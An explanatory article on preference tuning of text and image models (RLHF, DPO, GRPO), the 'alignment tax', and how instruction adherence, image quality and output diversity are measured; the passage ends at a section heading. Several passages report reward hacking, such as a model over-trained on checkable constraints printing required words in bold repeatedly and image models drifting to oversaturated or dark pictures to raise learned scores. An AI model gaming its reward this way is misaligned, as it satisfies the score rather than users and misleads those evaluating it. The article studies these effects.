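# What preference tuning costs: measuring instruction adherence against fidelity, diversity and calibration

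## What is preference tuning, and what can it cost?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training generative models, the AI systems that write text or make images. The developer takes a model that already works, gathers judgements about which of its outputs are better, and trains it to produce outputs like those more often. The judgements come from people or from a second model trained to predict what people would choose. Most widely used chatbots and many image generators have undergone some form of preference tuning.

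People like a model's answers more after preference tuning. But the tuning can also make the model worse in ways that their judgements did not cover. For example, its answers may become more alike, or it may sound more confident than its accuracy justifies. Researchers often call such losses the "alignment tax", a term that obscures how much they disagree about what anyone has shown.

### From base model to tuned model

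A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model that had also gone through the later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

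Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them, token by token. Preference tuning follows. Lambert stresses that, unlike SFT, it applies the training signal to a whole answer at once and teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Many developers now add a further stage in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. That stage is hard to separate cleanly from preference tuning, especially for images, where the "preference" may come from software that counts the objects in a picture. In the broad sense, preference tuning includes any training on comparisons or reward scores that steers a model towards preferred outputs.

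The recipe that most later work varies comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a way to score any answer the model might give, and nobody can pay people to read them all. So they trained a reward model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking broke down into pairs, with a winner *y_w* and a loser *y_l*. The reward model, itself a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number *r*, learned to minimise

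$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here *x* is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two rewards therefore has a definite meaning: it is the log odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. A lead of 1 predicts a preference 73% of the time.

The reward model only roughly approximates human preferences. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. A model trained hard against such a score can learn to produce outputs that score well but that people would not like. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and it is why almost every method limits the training in some way.

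### The objective

The brake and the reward together make up one objective, which nearly all the methods share:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

π is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible output *y* given a prompt *x*. *D* is the collection of training prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers to prompts drawn from *D*. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the frozen copy. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the tuned model, of the logarithm of each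 output's new probability divided by its old one, and it is zero if the distribution hasn't changed. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Suppose that when asked to name a cat, the reference model gives each of four names a quarter of the time, and the tuned model always gives the same one of the four. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty for this change is 0.028 units of reward. A reward difference of that size corresponds to labelers preferring the higher-scoring answer only 50.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested different values of β, human ratings were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

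Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to pursue this objective. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score is above the estimate and less likely if it is below. It also clips each update, which removes the benefit of changing a token's probability very far in one step. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 scored answers to about 31,000 prompts. PPO requires running several large networks at once, which takes a lot of computing power.

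Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and, in its basic form, the sampling too. It works straight from a fixed set of winning and losing answers, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by β times the log ratio of a response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. Training widens the gap between the log ratio for the preferred response and that for the rejected one. According to Lambert, DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF with fewer components. The paper appeared in May 2023, but strong models trained with DPO followed only that autumn, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

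Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) goes back to sampling but does without PPO's value function. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs, and each output's score counts only relative to its siblings:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group. Outputs with a positive *A* become more likely and the rest less so. A group whose members all score the same has nothing to teach except through the KL penalty. And since the formula divides by the spread of the scores, a group whose scores barely differ can push the model about as hard as one whose scores differ widely.

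### Why the same objective fits images

Diffusion and flow image generators start from random noise and remove it. In the flow version, training blends a real picture *x*₀ with noise *x*₁ in proportion *t*, so that *x_t* = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁, and a network learns the direction from one to the other. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and follows that direction back in small steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model, takes 40 steps by default. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a decision and gives the reward once the picture is finished. Together, the steps define a probability for each picture given the prompt, so the objective above still applies, with π as the image model and *y* as the picture. A flow model normally turns the same noise into the same picture, but reinforcement learning needs varied attempts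 to compare, so *Flow-GRPO* adds a little randomness at every step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged. DPO also has an image version, Diffusion-DPO. The scores can come from human annotators, a learned reward model or hand-built checks, and *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) points out that the last two make it cheap to run many rounds of tuning.

### The axes

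Instruction adherence is how closely an output follows its prompt. People who work on images also call it prompt adherence. It fails when someone asks for three red cups on a blue tablecloth and gets two. Fidelity, for images, means realism and freedom from visual defects. A portrait can match every detail of its prompt and still show a hand with six fingers. The closest equivalent for text is faithfulness, which means agreement with a given source or with the facts. A lease summary that misstates the deposit is unfaithful even if it reads smoothly.

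Diversity is how much outputs differ, either across repeated tries at one prompt or across prompts. If a parent asks for a new bedtime story every evening and keeps getting the same fox in the same forest, the outputs lack diversity. A large drop in diversity after training is usually called diversity collapse or mode collapse. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Askell, Bai and colleagues write in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that a calibrated assistant "should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence". An assistant that gives twenty train times with 95% confidence in each, and gets six wrong, is not calibrated.

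Higher scores on these axes are not always better. A question about the capital of France doesn't need diverse answers, and some of a base model's variety comes from rambling. A drop in measured diversity makes a model worse only if the lost variety was worth having.

### Dominance and frontiers

When models are scored on several axes, there is usually no single best one. The standard way to compare them is Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. One model Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the definition in symbols. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

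Suppose three image models have these invented scores out of 100 for prompt adherence and diversity. P, the untuned model, scores 40 and 90. Q, after one kind of preference tuning, scores 70 and 60. R, after another kind, scores 75 and 80. R dominates Q because it scores higher on both measures, so there is no reason to use Q if only these two measures matter. Neither P nor R dominates the other, because P is more diverse and R follows prompts better. P and R therefore form the frontier, and the choice between them depends on what the user wants.

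### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" is older than preference tuning of chatbots, and at first it had a wider meaning. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and described "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost ability. It describes two extremes: no tax, where an aligned system loses nothing and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one, and a maximal tax, where aligning the system makes it useless.

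Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in language models. They gave each model a long prompt of fourteen example conversations, each showing a polite and accurate assistant, or trained it to behave as though the prompt were there, but they did not use preference tuning. They then ran ability tests with and without the prompt on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and reported the results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by an amount that hardly depended on model size. Changing the test's formatting moved the scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might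 well reduce ability.

RLHF did. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and it invented facts about half as often when working from a supplied text. But Ouyang and colleagues found that plain PPO training had lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, and they called this an alignment tax. They then tried a variant, PPO-ptx, which mixes the reward updates with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. It adds a third term to the objective, with a weight γ of its own. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when each test prompt included a few worked examples:

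| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, everyday inference (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss, and on HellaSwag it finished ahead of GPT-3. It recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, the score without examples fell from 27.53 for GPT-3 to 13.08 after PPO, and the mixture raised it only to 15.23. The supervised model scored 15.79, so most of the loss came before any reward model was used. This split between stages is approximate because PPO started from a slightly different model, whose supervised stage was shorter and included some pretraining text. The measured loss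 therefore depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples and on which earlier model is the baseline.

Ouyang and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP by raising β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. They raised it to 2, a hundred times its usual value, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. The scores still did not fully recover, and reward fell sharply.

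### Three claims under one word

Writers use "tax" and "trade-off" for three claims of very different strength. The invented models P, Q and R are enough to show how the claims differ.

Tuning took P to Q and lowered diversity by 30 points. One careful before-and-after comparison is enough to establish this loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax the same way, as the pretrained model's score minus its score after safety training. The difference doesn't show whether another recipe would have lost less. In this case one would have, since R lost only 10 points and gained more adherence.

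Two axes trade off along a frontier. Among existing models, moving from P to R increases adherence but reduces diversity. Showing this requires a series of models trained with different values of β or different amounts of training, preferably using more than one method. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots checkpoints from SFT and DPO runs this way, and the two methods trace different curves. A measured frontier applies only to the methods that produced it, and a new method can move it, as the training method in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) did.

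If no method could avoid the tradeoff, nobody would ever build a model that scores 75 for adherence and 90 for diversity. Experiments alone cannot establish that the tradeoff is unavoidable, since the next method might avoid it. Establishing it requires an argument about the objective, the data or the axes themselves. Sometimes that argument is trivial, as when a model that must always give the single most popular answer cannot also give varied ones. For most pairs of axes the argument is not trivial, and the serious attempts begin from the exact solution of the objective above.

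Papers often describe a loss as a trade-off, which is a stronger claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the alignment tax as an "expected trade-off", making the stronger claim part of the definition. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on self-improving systems, uses the heading "Fundamental trade-off" for two milder statements, that aggressive optimisation for capability often degrades alignment and that strict alignment constraints can limit capability. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, write that the loss of calibration "appears to be an inherent side effect of current instruction tuning methods", which limits the claim to existing methods. They also call the trade-off fundamental, yet their main finding is that it is "not a strict trade-off", because averaging the weights of the model before and after tuning recovers much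 of the loss.

InstructGPT gives good reason for caution about the strongest claim. No value of β gave both high reward and good reading comprehension, and from that experiment alone one would have concluded that no setting could. But giving enough weight to another term, which the experiment did not vary, restored the small model's reading scores with a minor loss of reward.

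## How are instruction adherence and output quality scored?

To tell whether tuning helped or hurt a model, researchers compare its scores from before and after. A short program, another AI model or people may assign these scores, and all of them can miss losses that a user would notice at once.

### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that uses only instructions a simple program can verify. It has 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts adds one to three of these instructions to an ordinary request.

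Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail an answer for a trivial reason. If the prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. Loose scoring therefore passes an answer if any of eight versions passes the check: the original, and copies without the bold markers, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. This also produces some false passes, since an answer that is over a word limit may fit once its first line is removed. An "IFEval score" can be any of four numbers, because strict and loose scores can each be calculated per prompt or per instruction. In 2023 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. The corresponding figures for individual instructions were 83.6% and 85.4%.

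None of the four depends on whether the answer is good. One IFEval prompt requires an answer of fewer than 487 words to the question of who built the first artificial ice rink. A short answer that named the wrong person would still pass the word-count check.

Training can exploit this gap. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, so they wrote IFBench, with 58 new ones. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it, while some models with 2 billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval. They then used GRPO to further train a version of Tülu 3 that had already gone through DPO, with the checking programs as the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge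 model compares whole answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained model, given a problem about a flower shop's profits and a list of words to include, printed the words in bold over and over. Adding a reward model's score to the reward brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models that satisfy more constraints tend to give lower-quality responses. These models also differ in many other ways, so the Tülu experiment is better evidence that the training causes the loss of quality.

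Frontier models now score nearly 100% on IFEval, and newer tests are harder. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads several constraints over a multi-turn conversation. Most models' pass rate with three constraints is only about a third of their pass rate with one. *LIFT* (2026) points out that every constraint in IFEval and IFBench applies to the whole answer, and adds constraints that apply to only part of it, as well as requirements about content.

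### Win rates from a model judge

Most requests can't be checked by counting words, so AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model. The judge compares two answers to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline model, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. AlpacaEval has 805 fairly simple prompts, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones drawn from questions people asked chatbots on a public comparison site.

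Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. When the same GPT-4 model was told to be more concise or more verbose, its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from about 23% to 64%. AlpacaEval's length control corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length between the answers. It then estimates the win rate if the lengths had been equal, which narrowed the range to about 42% to 52%. Arena-Hard offers a similar correction that also covers headings, lists and bold text.

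Such a correction removes only the effects of features that someone chose to measure. It can also remove part of a real improvement. For example, if tuning taught a model to include a useful worked example, the answers got longer because they got better, and controlling for length lowers the measured gain.

The choice of judge also matters, mostly for the level of the scores. In *ComplexIF*, changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking stable. *IGenBench* (2026), a test of AI-made infographics, compared judges from Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI. One image generator got 47% from Google's judge and 57% from Zhipu's, yet the rankings of ten generators correlated at 0.95 or more for every pair of judges. A judge that is equally harsh on every model does little harm to a before-and-after comparison, but one that favors longer answers distorts it badly if tuning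 makes answers longer.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, tests this by subtracting the consensus of three human raters from the judge's score for each text. It then compares the differences across model families. A GPT judge showed some preference for GPT models in one of the benchmark's settings, but excluding GPT scores of GPT texts did not change the models' ranking. In *IGenBench*, Google's judge gave two of Google's own generators lower scores than the other judges did. Family bias is therefore worth measuring for each judge.

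### Does the picture match the prompt?

For images, the oldest common measure of adherence is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to convert the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, then takes the cosine similarity between them. CLIPScore works for any prompt, but it doesn't show what went wrong and is weak on details such as the number of objects.

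Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, replaced the single similarity with a series of checks. Their 553 prompts follow simple templates, such as "a photo of four giraffes" or one that asks for two objects in two different colours. The checks run as follows:

1. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in the picture. The program keeps those with a confidence above 0.3, or 0.9 for counting prompts, where the detector tends to report too many.
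2. The program checks that the required objects are there and, if the prompt gives a number, that the count matches.
3. For prompts about position, it compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes. They must be a minimum distance apart to count as left, right, above or below.
4. For prompts about colour, it crops the picture to each object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose among colour names.
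5. The image passes only if every element is right. The final score averages the pass rates of six kinds of task.

On 1,200 images, GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore matched them 80% of the time, even with a pass mark tuned separately for each task, and was 22 points behind GenEval on counting. GenEval's known weaknesses were overlapping objects, objects with holes (the background shows through and can skew the colour check) and simple drawings such as clip art.

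The detector learned from COCO, a set of ordinary photographs, and image generators have since moved away from the kinds of picture it handles well. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift. They collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators. These are some of the scores, as percentages, without any rewriting of the prompts:

| Image model | GenEval's score | Human score |
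|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scored the oldest model about 2 points too high and Google's Gemini 17.7 points too low. It ranked Gemini below both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. With more detailed prompts, Gemini reached 96.7% by human judgement, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, far less than its error on Gemini. In *EPIC* (2026), which describes a way of steering image generation, GPT-5.5 audited 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't estimate how many wrong images GenEval passes.

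Newer measures put questions to a model that can look at pictures. VQAScore asks one question about the whole prompt and takes the probability of a yes:

$$\text{VQAScore}=P\big(\text{“Yes”}\mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this image show \{prompt\}?”}\big)$$

An older method, TIFA, has a language model break the prompt into questions and calculates the share answered correctly from the image. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) found that TIFA and several other measures based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, which only measures the similarity between two lists of numbers. This was particularly true on a hard set of real errors made by image generators.

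GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms": objects, attributes, counts or relations. In the human study, the best model got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. For the automatic score, Soft-TIFA, a model answers one question per atom, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. Kamath and colleagues found that a correct image outscored an incorrect one 94.5% of the time with Soft-TIFA, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA, all using the same underlying model.

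Soft-TIFA is better for ranking than for estimating how many images are correct. It scored Gemini at 44.6, while human annotators scored it at 31.0. Part of the gap arises because Soft-TIFA takes a geometric mean over an image's atoms. If an image has ten atoms and the question-answering model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, the image scores 0.63. A human annotator would mark the whole image wrong.

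Question-answering scores drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three successive versions of the Qwen vision model. Each version matched human judgement well on image generators that predated it, but less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA drifted less, though they warn that it may still drift over a longer period. Tuning also changes how a model's pictures look, so the same problem could arise within a single study.

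### Image quality and learned preference

Kamath and colleagues asked annotators both whether an image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, to help them keep the two judgements apart. *DynEval* (2026) also scores adherence and image quality together, because existing automatic evaluators often miss failures or score them inconsistently.

The traditional quality measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard image-recognition network converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into lists of features. FID then compares the two sets as if each were a bell-shaped cloud of points:

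$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average of the features, Σ is their covariance (how they vary together), and *r* and *g* stand for real and generated. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator whose images all had exactly the right average features would still get a bad score because the images wouldn't vary. So FID can worsen because images look less real or because they look more alike, and the score alone doesn't show which. FID ignores the prompt and cannot score a single picture. It also penalizes any departure from the reference images, including one that users like.

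Other scorers rate one image at a time. An aesthetic predictor is a small regression on top of CLIP that estimates how attractive people would find the image. DeQA is a vision-language model trained to rate visible damage such as distortion and spoiled texture. Neither measures adherence, and a sharp, clean image of a six-fingered hand may have little of the damage DeQA rates.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are image reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. Liu and colleagues say that PickScore measures both visual quality and how well an image matches the prompt, and that ImageReward also measures harmlessness. Ghosh and colleagues object that such scores combine several qualities into one number.

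Preference data mixes adherence with quality because it records which of two pictures an annotator chose but not why. For example, a prompt might ask for three cups, and the annotator might see one picture with two cups in beautiful light and another with three cups in flat light. If the right number of cups adds 1 unit of reward and the better light adds 1.5, the picture with the wrong number leads by 0.5, and the model predicts that 62% of people would choose it. Tuning on this score could raise it by improving the lighting even as the counting got worse, so a higher preference score is weak evidence of better adherence.

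### Glossy pictures and circular tests

Learned scores also have their own biases. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that training on HPSv2 pushed an image model towards over-saturated colours, while training on UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, pushed it towards unnaturally dark pictures. With UnifiedReward, the score rose steadily as the pictures got darker. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the spread of scores, which lets a tiny bias in the scorer have a large effect on training when the pictures in a group are similar.

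*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving image models, detects visual styles that the prompt did not request by asking a vision-language model four yes/no questions about each test picture. This is more informative than an aesthetic score, which may reward those styles.

Two aesthetic predictors may disagree. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) tested many tuned models with two versions of an aesthetic predictor, each built on a different CLIP network. For one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned on automatically distorted negative examples, the tuned model's picture scored higher than the original's on 42% of prompts with the larger network and 55% with the smaller one. Whether tuning appeared to make pictures uglier or prettier therefore depended on the predictor.

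The most serious mistake is to grade a model with the scorer that trained it, or with a closely related one. Liu and colleagues trained an image model on PickScore without a KL penalty. Its quality scores held up even though its pictures had collapsed into a single style, and the researchers suggest that the quality scores overlap with PickScore. A scorer less closely related to the training reward can detect damage that the reward misses. Two of their models, trained on GenEval's checks, both scored 95% on GenEval but scored 4.01 and 2.77 on DeQA.

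To guard against circular evaluation, Bansal and colleagues used ImageReward and one aesthetic predictor to select training examples, and kept PickScore, HPSv2 and a second aesthetic predictor for testing only. With Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tuned model beat the original on 67% to 69% of prompts by the scorers used in selection and on 67% to 72% by the others. This is good evidence against overfitting to one scorer's quirks, but weaker evidence against overfitting to a taste the scorers share, since PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all trained on similar choices between generated pictures.

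Scores also vary by chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that with one picture per prompt, chance moves a GenEval 2 score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for a FLUX model. Using four pictures per prompt halves this variation.

### What blind human comparison adds

In a blind comparison, people choose between outputs without knowing which model made them. They can object to flaws that no automatic score covers, such as a garish sky or a mangled hand, and the tuned model has not trained directly on their judgments. In Bansal and colleagues' study, three annotators ranked pictures from the original model and two tuned versions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ranked the new method's picture first most often for both sets of prompts, but its share of first places varied widely, from 49% on one set to 78% on the other.

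Human comparisons are expensive, so samples are often small. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had nine people compare anonymised 35-word openings from real text and twelve text generators. Each generator had several dozen comparisons, so the study sensibly sorted them only into broad tiers. A 60% win rate over 50 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 74%. The study also used the human verdicts to test two automatic judges. One judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.67, while the other's hardly correlated at all.

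Raters also weigh adherence and taste in their own ways, unless the study asks about each separately. The pairwise format hides repetition, because each rater sees too few images to notice it. Suppose a publisher wants a hundred different portraits of doctors, and a tuned model returns the same woman in the same soft light every time. If each rater compares one of these portraits with one from the untuned model, and 70% prefer the tuned model's, its win rate is 70%. The win rate would be the same if the tuned model had produced a hundred different doctors who were each as appealing.

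## How is diversity measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers measure diversity on whole sets of outputs, because pairwise comparisons hide repetition. They use many measures, which can move in opposite directions. For example, the same training can make a model's stories more varied by one measure and less varied by another.

### One prompt or many, wording or meaning

Diversity within one prompt can differ from diversity across prompts. If a model always writes the same story when asked about dragons, another when asked about pirates and a third when asked about trains, it has no diversity within a prompt but plenty across the three.

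Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured within-prompt diversity in Olmo 3, an open family of language models. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt, scored each set, and averaged the scores over prompts. An across-prompt score instead pools outputs from many prompts. Much of the variety then comes from the prompts, since answers about tax law and volcanoes will differ regardless of the model. Such a score is useful only for comparing models on the same prompts.

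Outputs can also differ in wording without differing in meaning. "The train was late" and "We waited ages on the platform because the 8:15 didn't show up" have almost no words in common but mean much the same thing.

### Measuring wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.8. The score falls as texts get longer, because a long text has to reuse words.

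Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this. It divides the number of different n-grams, *U*, by the number one would expect from *T* random draws out of a vocabulary of size *V*:

$$\text{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Suppose a program picks words at random from a list of 10,000. In 100 words it will use about 99.5 different ones, and in 10,000 words about 6,321. Distinct-1 falls from 0.995 to 0.632, although the program hasn't changed, while EAD is about 1 both times. EAD's correction is only approximate for real text, because people use some words more often than others. Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over *n* from 1 to 5.

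### Measuring meaning

To compare meanings, researchers convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network assigns so that similar texts get similar lists. The most common score is the mean pairwise distance. For *K* outputs with embeddings *e*₁ to *e_K*, it is

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A score of 0 means the embeddings all point the same way, and a score near 1 means the outputs have little in common that the network can detect.

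Another approach uses an inference classifier, a model trained to estimate whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, and average the result over both directions. The diversity score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs, so it is near 0 when the outputs imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions predominate. A high score is ambiguous. On contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictory answers reflected a range of views or incoherence.

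The Vendi Score converts similarities into an effective number of different outputs. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where a common measure of diversity is the exponential of the entropy of the species distribution. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of outputs, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by the number of outputs. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, add up to 1 and take the place of the species' shares:

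$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

For two outputs with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical outputs score 1. If the outputs are entirely different, *s* is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If *s* is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.199 and the score is about 1.22, so the second output adds about a fifth as much variety as an entirely different one would.

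The Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance often use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. They can also disagree. A set of 16 stories made up of eight copies each of two unrelated stories has a mean pairwise distance of 0.53 and a Vendi Score of 2. A set of 16 different stories in which every pair has a similarity of 0.47 has the same mean distance but a Vendi Score of 7.7.

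### Variety, balance and disparity

The measures disagree because "diversity" covers several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a long-standing division into three properties. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. For a set of stories, these could be the number of plots, how evenly the stories are spread over the plots, and how much the plots differ.

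Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures. They built sequences of datasets in which only one of the three properties increased, and checked whether each measure rose with it. Some datasets were artificial clouds of points and others were texts on Wikipedia topics. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and summarises its structure, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest property for the measures to detect.

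Each of these datasets had 10,000 items, but studies of tuning usually compare ten or twenty outputs per prompt, so the ranking of measures may not hold for them. The naming problems also affect tuning studies. For example, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. On a creative-writing test, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD, a measure of wording, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a fully trained one, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the trained model uses varied phrasing for much the same content. Repetition may also contribute, because EAD pools all the text, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase scores low even if its 16 stories have different plots.

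Two diversity measures can disagree even when both are meant to capture more than wording. On a Python programming test, after one round of DPO, the distance between correct programs fell from 0.167 to 0.113 when measured with an embedding designed for code. But the difference between their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, rose from 0.591 to 0.674.

### Counting answers a user would find different

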